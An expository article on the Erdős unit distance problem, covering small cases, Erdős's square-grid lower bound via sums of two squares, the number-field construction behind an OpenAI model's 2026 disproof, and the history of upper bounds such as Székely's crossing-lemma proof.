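# The Erdős unit distance problem and its disproof by an OpenAI model

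## The problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946 and the answer of May 2026

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem: how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart? He came to conjecture that the largest possible number of such pairs grows barely faster than n itself, and for decades most specialists agreed with him, but the conjecture is false. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its unreleased AI models had disproved it with point sets that contain more unit distances than Erdős thought possible. The construction uses algebraic number theory, the study of factorisation in enlarged systems of whole numbers, which few people would have expected to apply to a question about points in the plane.

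In their 2005 book of open problems, which OpenAI quotes, Brass, Moser and Pach called this "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry", the branch of mathematics that counts configurations of points, lines and circles. The choice of unit doesn't matter, because if some distance d occurs many times in a set, scaling the whole set can make d equal 1.

### Small numbers of points

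Three points can form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, so all three pairs are at distance 1. Four points can give five such pairs if two of these triangles share a side. Six is impossible because the fourth point would have to be at distance 1 from all three corners of a triangle, and the only point equally far from all three is the centre, which is about 0.577 from each. Seven points can give 12 pairs if they are the corners and centre of a regular hexagon, where the six sides and the six spokes all have length 1.

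Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* compares two obvious arrangements of nine points. A straight line of evenly spaced dots gives eight pairs at distance 1, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. The maximum is 18, and one way to reach it contains an idea that the disproof also uses. Take a unit triangle and make three copies of it, shifted so that the three copies of each corner form another unit triangle, turned at a different angle. The three copies contain nine unit distances, and the three triangles formed by matching corners contain nine more. Copying the whole figure in the same way along a third triangle gives 27 points and 81 pairs. Using k triangles, with angles chosen so that no two points coincide, gives 3^k points, each at distance 1 from 2k others, and therefore k × 3^k pairs.

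Finding a good arrangement is much easier than proving that no better one exists. For seven points there are 131 networks with 12 links, and only the hexagon with its centre can be drawn in the plane with every link of length 1. For 21 points and 57 links there are about 2.6 × 10^32 candidate networks. Ágoston and Pálvölgyi (2020), in *An improved constant factor for the unit distance problem*, settled the case of 15 points, where the maximum is 37. Alexeev, Mixon and Parshall (2024), in *The Erdős unit distance problem for small point sets*, extended this to 21 points, where the maximum is 57. Their computer search kept only networks that avoid 74 small forbidden patterns, such as four points all linked to one another, and then tested whether each remaining network could be drawn with every link of length 1. For 21 points, 149 candidates avoided the forbidden patterns, and five of those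 can be drawn. For 22 points they showed only that the maximum is 60 or 61.

These exact values provide almost no evidence for or against Erdős's conjecture, which is about what happens as n grows without limit. The number 57 is roughly 21^1.33, and 18 is roughly 9^1.32. If exponents this large persisted for large n, the conjecture would be false, but values for so few points cannot show whether they persist.

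### How fast the maximum grows

U(n) is the largest number of unit-distance pairs that any n points in the plane can have. Points spaced one unit apart on a line show that U(n) is at least n − 1, and a unit square grid gives about 2n pairs. In both arrangements, doubling the number of points roughly doubles the number of pairs.

If a count grows like n^a, its exponent is a, and doubling n multiplies the count by 2^a. The line and the plain grid have exponent 1. The exponent would be 2 if every pair of points could be at distance 1, since n points form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but a 1984 theorem rules out any exponent above 4/3.

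The triangle construction has n = 3^k points and k × 3^k unit-distance pairs. That is n log₃ n pairs, where log₃ n is the number of times one must multiply by 3 to get from 1 to n. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, but the factor log₃ n grows so slowly that, written as a power of n, its exponent tends to 0 as n increases. Mathematicians write such growth as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for any quantity that tends to 0. Erdős's own construction, a square grid with carefully chosen spacing, gives more pairs, n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. This is still n^(1+o(1)), because C/log log n also tends to 0, though extremely slowly.

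A fixed exponent above 1 behaves differently, even one as small as 1.014, which the mathematician Will Sawin obtained by refining the new method. The table compares the extra factor from the triangles, log₃ n, with the extra factor in n^1.014, which is n^0.014.

| Number of points n | log₃ n | n × log₃ n as a power of n | n^0.014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 12.6 | n^1.183 | 1.2 |
| 10^100 | 210 | n^1.023 | 25 |
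| 10^200 | 419 | n^1.013 | 631 |
| 10^1,000 | 2,096 | n^1.003 | 10^14 |
| 10^10,000 | 20,959 | n^1.0004 | 10^140 |

At a million points, the triangles give a much larger factor than the fixed power does. The two factors are equal near n = 10^185. After that the fixed power gives the larger one, by a factor of nearly 50 billion at 10^1,000 points. The third column shows the triangles' exponent falling towards 1 as the o(1) term shrinks, while the exponent of n^1.014 stays the same.

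A construction with n^1.014 unit distances needs a much larger n to beat Erdős's grid. If we take C = 1 for illustration and use natural logarithms, n^0.014 overtakes n^(1/log log n) only once n has more than 10^30 digits. For a million points, or a trillion, the grid is therefore still the better choice. But Erdős's question was about the limit as n grows, and any fixed positive power of n eventually overtakes n^(C/log log n).

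### The conjecture and the theorem that refutes it

Erdős conjectured that U(n) is at most n^(1+o(1)). This means that for every ε > 0, no set of n points in the plane has more than n^(1+ε) unit distances once n is sufficiently large. The conjecture is false if, for even one ε, this bound fails at arbitrarily large n.

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem that refutes the conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large finite sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Nine mathematicians who had studied the model's proof wrote the paper as a companion to OpenAI's announcement. It contains a simplified proof and their comments.

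The result is new because ε is fixed. If ε could shrink as n grows, Erdős's grid would already satisfy the statement, with ε equal to C/log log n. The model's original proof established that a suitable ε exists but did not give its value. The theorem shows that U(n) exceeds n^(1+ε) for infinitely many n, but it does not determine the true exponent, and a wide gap remains between the lower bound of 1.014 and the upper bound of 4/3.

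The OpenAI researcher Mehtaab Sawhney told Scientific American that the new arrangement is too difficult to draw on paper, even with only a few dots.

### The date, and two results of July 2026

OpenAI published the disproof on 20 May 2026, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives the same date. Two other AI results in mathematics followed in July and may be confused with it. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture around 10 July. That problem, from the 1970s, is about covering a network with loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that on 19 July an Anthropic employee announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture,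 found with the company's AI model. That problem, from 1939, is about when a map between spaces has an inverse.

The label "80-year-old problem" can be ambiguous. Scientific American applied it in May to the unit distance conjecture, which was posed in 1946. But Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, argues that the July problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, is at least 80 years old too. Zhang cites a 1987 letter in which the graph theorist W. T. Tutte recalled the conjecture as established "in mathematical conversation long before anyone thought of publishing it". Tutte gave no year for those conversations, and the early paper he mentioned dates from 1948, so 80 years is an estimate. The month and subject are a safer way to tell the two results apart.

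### Points as complex numbers

The disproof represents each point (x, y) of the plane as the complex number x + yi, where i is the square root of −1. The absolute value |x + yi| = √(x² + y²) is the point's distance from the origin, and the distance between two points z and w is |z − w|. Two points are therefore one unit apart exactly when their difference has absolute value 1, which means it lies on the circle of radius 1 around the origin.

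This notation is useful because complex numbers can be multiplied and divided, and their absolute values satisfy |zw| = |z| × |w|. Multiplying or dividing two numbers of absolute value 1 therefore gives more numbers of absolute value 1.

Suppose that U is a finite set of such numbers, containing −u whenever it contains u, and that P is a set of n points. Any two points z and z + u of P, with u in U, form a unit-distance pair. If adding an element of U to a point of P nearly always gives another point of P, then each point has nearly as many partners as U has elements, and the number of pairs is about half of n times the size of U. For example, U can be the six corners of a regular hexagon centered at the origin and P a large patch of the triangular grid, which gives about 3n pairs. To refute the conjecture, one needs a U whose size grows like a fixed power of n, and a P for which adding an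 element of U to a point of P seldom gives a point outside P.

### Lattices and number fields

A lattice suits the second requirement. In a space of n dimensions, a lattice is a regular grid made up of every point that can be reached from the origin by whole-number steps in n independent directions. Adding or subtracting two lattice points gives another lattice point. If the elements of U belong to the lattice, adding one of them to a lattice point therefore never leads out of the lattice, and a finite piece of the lattice loses pairs only near its edge. The simplest example in the plane is the Gaussian integers, the complex numbers a + bi with a and b whole numbers, which form the ordinary square grid.

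Number fields supply lattices whose points can be multiplied together. A number field consists of the rational numbers, a root of some polynomial with rational coefficients, and everything that can be made from these by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Adding i gives the field Q(i), whose elements are the numbers a + bi with a and b rational. Its degree is 2, because two rational coordinates describe each element. Every number field contains a ring of integers, which corresponds to the whole numbers within the rationals. It consists of the elements that are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. In Q(i), these are the Gaussian integers.

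In most other fields the integers do not look like a grid at first. The field Q(√5), which also has degree 2, contains the integer √5 − 2, about 0.236. Its powers are also integers of the field, and they shrink towards 0. The square is about 0.056 and the cube about 0.013. The integers of Q(√5) therefore come arbitrarily close together on the number line, whereas the points of a lattice must keep a minimum distance from one another. Plotting each integer a + b√5 as the point (a + b√5, a − b√5) does give a lattice, in two dimensions. As the powers of √5 − 2 approach 0, their second coordinates move further from 0, starting at −√5 − 2, about −4.236.

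The same procedure turns the integers of a field of degree d into a lattice in d dimensions. For the fields in the disproof, each coordinate is a complex number and accounts for two dimensions. Keeping only one coordinate gives the original numbers as points in the plane. Scientific American compares the result to a flattened shadow of a higher-dimensional grid.

### Split primes

The construction still needs a supply of numbers with absolute value 1, which comes from factorising primes. The number 5 is prime among the whole numbers, but among the Gaussian integers it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). The number 3 stays prime. The number 2 equals (1 + i)(1 − i), but 1 − i is 1 + i multiplied by −i, so in effect the same prime factor occurs twice. Number theorists say that 5 splits in Q(i), meaning that it has as many different prime factors as the degree of the field allows.

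In larger fields, a number may factor in several different ways. Number theorists restore unique factorization by using prime ideals, which are certain sets of integers of the field that take the place of prime numbers. A prime that splits in a field of degree 100 is the product of 100 different prime ideals.

Splitting matters because dividing a factor of 5 by its mirror image gives a new point on the unit circle. The quotient (2 + i)/(2 − i) equals (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1 because reflection in the horizontal axis does not change a number's distance from the origin. In a suitable field of degree 100, the factors of a single split prime form 50 mirror pairs, so there are 2^50, or about 10^15, ways to pick one factor from each pair. Not every choice leads to an actual number, since the factors are ideals, but in the right fields a large enough share of them do.

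Alon and colleagues begin with a sequence of number fields of increasing degree. The same ordinary prime splits in all of them, and the density of the lattice formed by each field's integers falls by at most a fixed factor per dimension. In each field, they combine the factors of that prime into numbers that have absolute value 1 in every coordinate. The count of these numbers grows exponentially with the degree, and their denominators all divide one fixed whole number. Dividing the field's integers by that whole number gives a finer lattice that contains all of these numbers, and a bounded window of this lattice contains many pairs of points that differ by one of them. Keeping a single complex coordinate of each point maps the window into the plane without merging any points and places each such pair exactly one unit apart. The number of points, n, grows at most exponentially with the degree,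 while the average number of partners per point grows at least exponentially. The number of unit distances therefore exceeds n by a factor of at least a fixed positive power of n.

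## Erdős's square grid and sums of two squares

In a square grid, some longer distances occur more often than the spacing between neighbouring points. In *On Sets of Distances of n Points*, the 1946 paper that posed the problem, Erdős obtained his lower bound of n^(1 + c/log log n) by shrinking the grid until one of these distances equals 1. Sheffer's textbook *Polynomial Methods and Incidence Theory* reports no improvement to the bound since 1946. According to Sawin's *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* (2026), OpenAI's disproof was the first.

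### Counting distances in a 20 by 20 grid

A step of a units across and b units up covers a distance of √(a² + b²). In a 20 by 20 grid of 400 points, such a step can start from (20 − |a|) × (20 − |b|) points without leaving the grid. Adding up these numbers for all steps of a given length counts every pair of points that distance apart twice, once in each direction, so the number of pairs is half the total.

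Four steps have length 1: right, left, up and down. Each fits in 19 × 20 = 380 places, for a total of 1,520. This counts every pair of points twice, once in each direction, so there are 760 pairs at distance 1. Eight steps have length √5, because a step can go 1 along either axis and 2 along the other, in either direction on each. Each fits in 19 × 18 = 342 places, so there are (8 × 342)/2 = 1,368 pairs at distance √5.

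Four steps move 5 units along an axis, and each fits in 15 × 20 = 300 places. Eight more steps cover the same distance by moving 3 units along one axis and 4 along the other, and each fits in 17 × 16 = 272 places. This counts each pair of points twice, once in each direction, so the distance 5 occurs (1,200 + 2,176)/2 = 1,688 times. The distance √65 comes from eight steps that combine 1 and 8, with 19 × 12 = 228 places each, and eight that combine 4 and 7, with 16 × 13 = 208 places each. It occurs (1,824 + 1,664)/2 = 1,744 times, and no distance occurs more often in this grid.

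Another theorem in Erdős's paper shows why the best unit is longer than the grid spacing. The smallest distance among n points can occur at most 3n − 6 times. Suppose every pair at that distance is joined by a line. No two lines cross, because a crossing would force two of the four endpoints closer together than the smallest distance, and a network without crossings has at most 3n − 6 lines. For 400 points the limit is 1,194, which is less than the count for √5. A set with more than 3n − 6 unit distances must therefore contain points less than one unit apart. When the grid is scaled so that √65 becomes 1, neighbouring points are about 0.124 apart.

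### Longer distances need larger grids

Every squared distance in the grid is a whole number m = a² + b². The number of steps of length √m is the number of ways to write m as a sum of two squares, counting different orders and signs separately. The table adds two longer distances and a 100 by 100 grid.

| m | Steps, apart from order and signs | Number of steps | Pairs, 20 by 20 | Pairs, 100 by 100 |
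|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 4 | 760 | 19,800 |
| 5 | (1, 2) | 8 | 1,368 | 38,808 |
| 25 | (0, 5), (3, 4) | 12 | 1,688 | 56,248 |
| 65 | (1, 8), (4, 7) | 16 | 1,744 | 72,144 |
| 325 | (1, 18), (6, 17), (10, 15) | 24 | 520 | 94,280 |
| 1,105 | (4, 33), (9, 32), (12, 31), (23, 24) | 32 | 0 | 98,176 |

In the small grid, 325 gives few pairs despite its 24 steps, because a step 18 units long nearly always leads out of the grid. None of the steps for 1,105 fit. In the 100 by 100 grid, 1,105 gives the most pairs, nearly 10 per point. As the grid grows, the loss at the edges matters less and the number of steps matters more, so the problem becomes finding whole numbers m that are sums of two squares in many ways without being too large.

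Erdős used the fact that, for some constant c, fewer than cn/√(log n) of the whole numbers up to 2n are sums of two squares. The roughly n²/2 pairs in the grid therefore share at most that many distances, so by averaging, at least a constant times n√(log n) pairs are the same distance apart. For large n this is fewer than the n log₃ n pairs from copying triangles, so m has to be chosen carefully to do better.

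### Factorising in the Gaussian integers

The number of steps depends on how m factorises. Suppose that every prime factor of m leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, as 5, 13, 17 and 29 do. If these primes occur in m with exponents k₁, k₂, …, kᵣ, then the number of ways to write m as a sum of two squares is

4 × (k₁ + 1) × (k₂ + 1) × … × (kᵣ + 1).

For 5, this gives 4 × 2 = 8 ways. For 25 = 5², it gives 4 × 3 = 12, and for 65 = 5 × 13, it gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. The last two rows of the table are 325 = 5² × 13, with 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, and 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17, with 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32.

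The formula follows from factorisation in the Gaussian integers. A step (a, b) corresponds to the Gaussian integer z = a + bi, and a² + b² is the product of z and its mirror image, a − bi. The number of steps of squared length m is therefore the number of Gaussian integers z whose product with their mirror image is m. Factorisation into Gaussian primes is unique, apart from the order of the factors and multiplication by 1, −1, i or −i, so the Gaussian prime factors of every such z are among those of m.

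Take m = 65. Here 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), so 65 has four Gaussian prime factors in two mirror pairs. If z contains 2 + i, its mirror image contains 2 − i, and the other way round. The product of the two must contain each of the four factors exactly once, so z takes one factor from each pair. The four choices are

- (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
- (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i
- (2 − i)(3 + 2i) = 8 + i
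- (2 − i)(3 − 2i) = 4 − 7i

Multiplying each of these by 1, −1, i and −i gives all 16 steps of length √65.

A repeated prime gives fewer new choices. For m = 25, z needs two factors, each either 2 + i or 2 − i. It can contain 2 + i twice, once or not at all, which gives 3 + 4i, 5 and 3 − 4i. In general, a prime with exponent k offers k + 1 choices, because only the number of factors of the first kind matters, and it can be anything from 0 to k. For a single prime such as 13, the formula gives eight ways, which are all the same sum, 2² + 3², with different orders and signs. *Sums of Two Squares and Lattices* also proves this uniqueness, using lattices instead of factorisation.

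Other primes never add solutions. A square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, so a sum of two squares never leaves remainder 3, and primes such as 3, 7 and 11 are not sums of two squares. They stay prime in the Gaussian integers, so there is no choice between mirror images. If 3 occurs in m to an odd power, there are no solutions. If it occurs to an even power, the steps get longer but their number stays the same, so 9 × 65 = 585 has the same 16 ways as 65, with steps three times as long. The prime 2 adds no solutions either, because its two Gaussian factors are in effect the same. Since 130 = 2 × 65, it also has 16 ways, but its steps are longer and fewer of them fit in the grid. In the 20 by 20 grid, √130 occurs 1,184 times, against 1,744 for √65.

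### The lower bound

Each new prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of steps. Let m be the product of the first t such primes, which gives 4 × 2^t steps of length √m. *A proof of Erdős’s lower bound for unit distances* takes a grid whose side L is at least 10√m. No step moves more than L/10 in either direction, so each one can start from at least (0.9L)² points, or 81% of the grid's n points. This counts each pair twice, once from each end, so the grid contains at least half of 4 × 2^t × 0.81n, or 1.62 × 2^t × n, pairs at distance √m.

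The smallest such grid has about 100m points. For several values of t, the table gives the grid's size and the number of pairs per point that this argument guarantees.

| Primes used | Points n | Pairs per point, at least | Total as a power of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (5 to 17) | 1.1 × 10^5 | 13 | n^1.22 |
| 10 (5 to 89) | 10^17 | 1,659 | n^1.19 |
| 20 (5 to 193) | 2.4 × 10^38 | 1.7 million | n^1.16 |
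| 40 (5 to 421) | 1.6 × 10^88 | 1.8 trillion | n^1.14 |

For the number of points in the last row, the triangle construction gives about 185 pairs per point. The grid gives far more, but its exponent is also falling, because each doubling requires multiplying m by a larger prime, from 5 for the first doubling to 421 for the fortieth.

To see how fast the exponent falls, one needs the size of m. About half of all primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4, so the i-th of them is roughly 2i log i, where log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of m is the sum of the logarithms of its t prime factors. Most of these are close to log t, at least in proportion, so log m is about t log t. Since n is only 100 times m, log n is also about t log t, which means that t is about log n/log log n. The factor 2^t is therefore about n^(log 2/log log n), and the number of unit distances after rescaling is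 at least

n^(1 + c/log log n),

where c can be any constant below log 2, or about 0.693, once n is large enough. For the last row of the table, log 2/log log n is 0.130, close to the 0.139 that the direct calculation gives.

If n falls between two of these grid sizes, we can use a slightly smaller grid and place the remaining points anywhere. Extra points never remove a unit distance, and for large n the loss from using a smaller grid is too small to affect the form of the bound. Erdős gave the whole argument in one sentence that relied on "well known theorems" about the equation u² + v² = m. In a footnote he said that the proof needed the prime number theorem for primes of the form 4k + 1, or some weaker fact about how often they occur.

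In Alon and colleagues, W. T. Gowers describes the construction as a circle of radius √m that contains a large set U of Gaussian integers, and a grid in which many differences between points belong to U. Dividing everything by √m moves U onto the unit circle, but U has only about n^(log 2/log log n) elements, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

### Why the grid cannot reach a fixed power

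A cleverer choice of m doesn't help, because no whole number has enough divisors. If all the prime factors of m leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, the product (k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1)…(kᵣ + 1) is also the number of divisors of m, since a divisor can contain the i-th prime anywhere from 0 to kᵢ times. Other primes add divisors without adding ways to write m as a sum of two squares. There are therefore at most 4d(m) steps of length √m, where d(m) is the number of divisors of m. Each of the n grid points has at most 4d(m) others at distance √m, and this counts each pair twice, so the distance occurs at most 2n × d(m) times. Every squared distance in the grid is less than 2n, so the bound depends on how many divisors a number below 2n can have.

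For every ε > 0 there is a constant C(ε) such that d(m) is at most C(ε) × m^ε. The proof uses the ratio d(m)/m^ε, which is a product over the primes dividing m. A prime p with exponent k contributes the factor (k + 1)/p^(kε). If p is at least 2^(1/ε), then p^(kε) is at least 2^k, which is at least k + 1, so the factor is at most 1. Only finitely many primes are smaller than 2^(1/ε), and each one's factor is bounded because p^(kε) grows exponentially with k while k + 1 grows linearly. The constant C(ε) is the product of the largest possible factors for these smaller primes. *New upper bounds for the number of divisors function* (Letendre and De Koninck, 2015) writes out this product.

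For ε = 1/2, only the primes 2 and 3 are below 2² = 4. The ratio (k + 1)/2^(k/2) is largest at k = 2, where it equals 3/2, and (k + 1)/3^(k/2) is largest at k = 1, where it equals 2/√3. The product of these maxima is √3, so no number m has more than √(3m) divisors. The number 12 reaches this bound, since it has six divisors and √(3 · 12) = 6.

For every ε > 0, the bound implies that each distance occurs at most 2C(ε) × n × (2n)^ε times in the grid. So for any fixed δ > 0, the square grid gives fewer than n^(1+δ) unit distances once n is large.

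A sharper result shows that Erdős's choice of m is essentially the best. Ramanujan's 1915 paper on highly composite numbers quotes Wigert's theorem that d(N) is less than 2^((1+ε) log N/log log N) for every ε > 0 and all sufficiently large N. Wigert also showed that d(N) exceeds the same expression with 1 − ε in place of 1 + ε for infinitely many N. *A problem of Ramanujan, Erdős and Kátai on the iterated divisor function* (2011) gives products of the first primes as examples of such N. Erdős's m uses only about every second prime, which roughly doubles the size of each factor, but doubling a large prime hardly changes its logarithm. Both products therefore give the same constant, log 2, and no distance in a square grid can give a larger one.

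OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a summary of the model's reasoning, includes several attempts to get around this limit. One uses the powers of (3 + 4i)/5, which are all different and all have absolute value 1, so they give infinitely many unit steps. But the k-th power has denominator 5^k, so a grid fine enough to contain it has spacing 1/5^k. Such a grid has only 4(2k + 1) unit steps, while a patch of it one unit wide has about 25^k points. The number of steps therefore grows only like log n. Another places several copies of a good grid far apart. This leaves the number of unit-distance pairs per point unchanged while n increases, so the exponent of n goes down.

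Using the constant log 2 instead of the illustrative C = 1 also gives a better estimate of where n^1.014 overtakes the best square grid. A new prime p doubles the number of steps and multiplies m^0.014 by p^0.014, which is less than 2 until p reaches about 3 × 10^21, so the grid stays ahead until n has on the order of 10^21 digits. Replacing the Gaussian integers with the integers of another fixed number field does not remove the limit, because Alon and colleagues give a similar bound on sums of two squares there.

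## Eighty years of attempts to prove an upper limit

No square grid has more than n^(1+o(1)) unit distances, but some other arrangement might. A proof of Erdős's conjecture would need an upper limit that holds for every set of n points. The best such limit proved so far is a constant times n^(4/3), and it dates from 1984.

### Two unit circles meet at most twice

Erdős's 1946 paper contained an upper bound of a constant times n^(3/2), which Alon and colleagues trace to the fact that two different unit circles meet in at most two points. All the points one unit away from a given point lie on the unit circle around it, so for any two points of the set, at most two others are one unit away from both.

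The bound follows from counting the triples made up of a point and two of its partners. A point with d partners belongs to d(d − 1)/2 such triples. The set has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points, each with at most two common partners, so there are at most n(n − 1) triples. If every point has d partners, then n × d(d − 1)/2 is at most n(n − 1), and d is at most about √(2n). Spreading the same total unevenly among the points produces more triples, so this limit also holds for the average number of partners. The number of unit distances is n/2 times this average, or at most about n^(3/2)/√2. For 400 points that is about 5,700, whereas the most frequent distance in the 20 by 20 grid occurs 1,744 times.

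The argument alone can't give a smaller exponent, because some abstract networks have a constant times n^(3/2) links even though no two points have more than two common partners. Improving the bound requires using how the circles lie in the plane.

### The bound n^(4/3) by counting crossings

Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984, using a method that Szemerédi and Trotter had developed for points and lines. László Székely published a much shorter proof in 1997. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) sketches Székely's proof, which depends on the fact, called the crossing lemma, that a network with many links has many crossings however one draws it.

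A drawing of n points with E links must have at least E − 3n crossings, because deleting one link at each crossing leaves a drawing with none, which can have at most 3n − 6 links. For large E this estimate is far too low, but random sampling improves it. Take a drawing with the smallest possible number of crossings, X. In such a drawing, links that share an endpoint never cross, so every crossing involves four different points. If E is at least 4n, keep each point with probability p = 4n/E and keep a link only if both its endpoints remain. On average, pn points, p²E links and p⁴X crossings remain, so the simple estimate gives

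p⁴X ≥ p²E − 3pn.

Substituting 4n/E for p turns this into X ≥ E³/(64n²). Doubling the number of links thus multiplies the guaranteed number of crossings by eight.

Székely's proof applies the lemma to a network made from unit circles:

1. Draw the unit circle around each of the n points, and let U be the number of unit-distance pairs. Each pair p, q puts q on the circle around p and p on the circle around q, so the circles pass through points of the set 2U times in total.
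2. If a circle passes through k points of the set, they divide it into k arcs. Treat each arc as a link between its two ends. This gives 2U links.
3. The lemma allows only one link between two points and no link from a point to itself. Discard every circle with only one or two points on it, which removes at most 2n arcs. Two points can still have two arcs between them, but no more, because only two unit circles pass through both. Keeping one arc for each such pair leaves at least half of the remaining arcs, so E is at least U − n. Senger's sketch leaves out this step.
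4. Two circles cross at most twice, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of circles. The drawing therefore has fewer than n² crossings.
5. If E is at least 4n, the lemma gives E³/(64n²) < n², so E is less than 4n^(4/3). U is then less than 4n^(4/3) + n, and this also holds if E is below 4n.

With these constants, the new bound is lower than Erdős's only when there are more than about 34,000 points. Ágoston and Pálvölgyi later reduced the factor in front of n^(4/3) to about 2, but did not change the exponent.

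### Why the exponent stayed at 4/3

Székely's proof uses only two properties of unit circles, that any two of them cross at most twice and that at most two pass through any two given points. Other families of curves also have these properties, and for some of them n^(4/3) is the correct order of growth.

Straight lines are the standard example. Take the points (x, y) with x from 1 to k and y from 1 to 2k², and the lines y = mx + b with m from 1 to k and b from 1 to k². There are 2k³ points and k³ lines, and every line passes through k of the points. The lines meet the points k⁴ times, which is a constant times n^(4/3), where n is the number of points. Pach, Raz and Solymosi (2025), in *Erdős's unit distance problem and rigidity*, note that all but one of the known proofs of the unit-distance bound also work for points and lines, so those proofs cannot give a smaller exponent. The exception,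 a method by János Pach and Gábor Tardos, also works for other families of curves, for which its bound is the best possible.

An example by Pavel Valtr is even closer to the original problem, because it changes only the meaning of distance. A norm is a way of measuring distance based on a convex shape, symmetric about the origin, called its unit ball. A point's distance from the origin is the factor by which the unit ball must be scaled for its boundary to reach that point. For Euclidean distance, the unit ball is a disc. If the boundary contains a straight segment, n points can have a constant times n² unit distances. If it contains none, the norm is strictly convex, and Székely's proof again gives an upper bound of a constant times n^(4/3).

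Valtr's norm reaches this limit, as Greilhuber, Schildkraut and Tidor explain in *More unit distances in arbitrary norms* (2024). Its unit ball is the set of points with |y| + x² ≤ 1, bounded by two parabolic arcs. Take a grid with horizontal spacing 1/k and vertical spacing 1/k². A step of i places across and j places up has length 1 in this norm exactly when |j| + i² = k². Each whole number i from −k to k gives one or two values of j, for a total of 4k unit steps. A grid with 10k columns and 10k² rows has n = 100k³ points, and each unit step stays inside the grid from at least 81% of them. Counting each pair once, this gives at least 1.62k × n unit distances, or about 0.35n^(4/3).

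The corresponding equation for Erdős's square grid, i² + j² = m, has few solutions because they depend on how m factorises. Valtr's equation has a solution for every i in the range because j appears only to the first power. Any proof of an exponent below 4/3 must therefore use a property that distinguishes the circle from Valtr's curve.

### Typical norms

Valtr's norm is unusual. *The number of unit distances is almost linear for most norms* (Matoušek, 2010) proves that under most norms in the plane, n points have at most a constant times n log n log log n unit distances. Here "most" means that the exceptions form a countable union of sets, where for each set, every region in the space of norms contains a smaller region that lies entirely outside it.

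In *Unit and distinct distances in typical norms*, Alon, Bucić and Sauermann (2023) removed the factor log log n by showing that most norms in the plane allow at most n log₂ n unit distances. In d dimensions, the limit is (d/2) × n log₂ n. Greilhuber and colleagues then constructed, for every norm, sets with at least 1 − o(1) times this number of unit distances, which settles the question for typical norms.

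The proof of the upper limit uses the unit vectors that lead from one point of the set to another. If none of them is a combination of the others with rational coefficients, at most (n/2) log₂ n pairs of points can differ by one of these vectors, which is the number of edges of a cube with n corners in log₂ n dimensions. If a set in the plane has more than n log₂ n unit distances, then for some number ℓ, there are ℓ unit vectors whose rational combinations include more than 2ℓ unit vectors, counting the original ones. Most norms have no such collection, because one can approximate any unit ball by a polygon with many short sides, and moving those sides slightly destroys the relations between the vectors.

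The Euclidean norm is one of the exceptions. Erdős's grid has more than n log₂ n unit distances for large n, and every step in it is a whole-number combination of one step across and one step up. OpenAI's disproof relies on many more relations of this kind among its unit vectors. It uses exponentially many unit vectors, all of which are rational combinations of only as many elements as the degree of the number field.

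### Attempts to go below n^(4/3)

Pach and colleagues proposed a way to use special properties of distance. They start from a set of n points with nearly n^(4/3) unit distances and show that it contains many small, dense networks of unit-distance pairs. Each network has one group of its points in a common subset of only slightly more than n^(1/3) points. A network is rigid if it could not be bent continuously into another shape were its links stiff bars joined at the points. If every small network had a rigid part with at least four points, these parts could take only a limited number of shapes, so very many of them would be congruent. Some distance would then occur in the common subset more often than the n^(4/3) bound allows for so few points.

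The rigid parts are still only conjectured to exist in networks with at least a constant times n^(7/6) links, drawn so that no point has all its neighbours on one line. Raz and Solymosi have proved the conjecture only for networks with at least n^(1+α) links, where α is greater than 1/2. Even a proof of the full conjecture would leave the exponent at 4/3, since it would only divide the bound by a constant times (log n)^(1/12). For n = 10^100, (log n)^(1/12) is about 1.6.

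Steven Senger released his unfinished attempt on 27 May 2026, a week after OpenAI's announcement renewed interest in the problem. He had done most of the work between 2015 and 2021. He planned to assume that some sets have a constant times n^(4/3) unit distances, then follow Székely's argument backwards until he reached a contradiction. In such a set, nearly all arcs must have about n^(2/3) crossings, and a fixed share of the points must have at least a constant times n^(1/3) partners.

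These crossings determine where many of the points lie. Let q and r be neighbouring points on the unit circle around p. The unit circle around another point x crosses the arc between them if x is within one unit of q or r but not both. These points lie in two crescents between the unit circles around q and r, so the crescents typically contain about n^(2/3) points of the set. Senger wanted to choose q and r as close together as possible, which would make the crescents very thin. He hoped that crowding so many points into them would produce an even closer pair, which would be a contradiction, but he couldn't prove it. He had largely abandoned the approach when Katz and Silier obtained results that appeared significantly stronger than his.

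As of December 2026, the best known upper bound is still a constant times n^(4/3). The online table *Erdős unit distance exponent* gave the same exponent in June 2026, and *Spencer-Szemerédi-Trotter unit-distance upper bound*, a page on the website of the proof-checking language Lean, reports only improvements to the constant since 1984.

### Distinct distances

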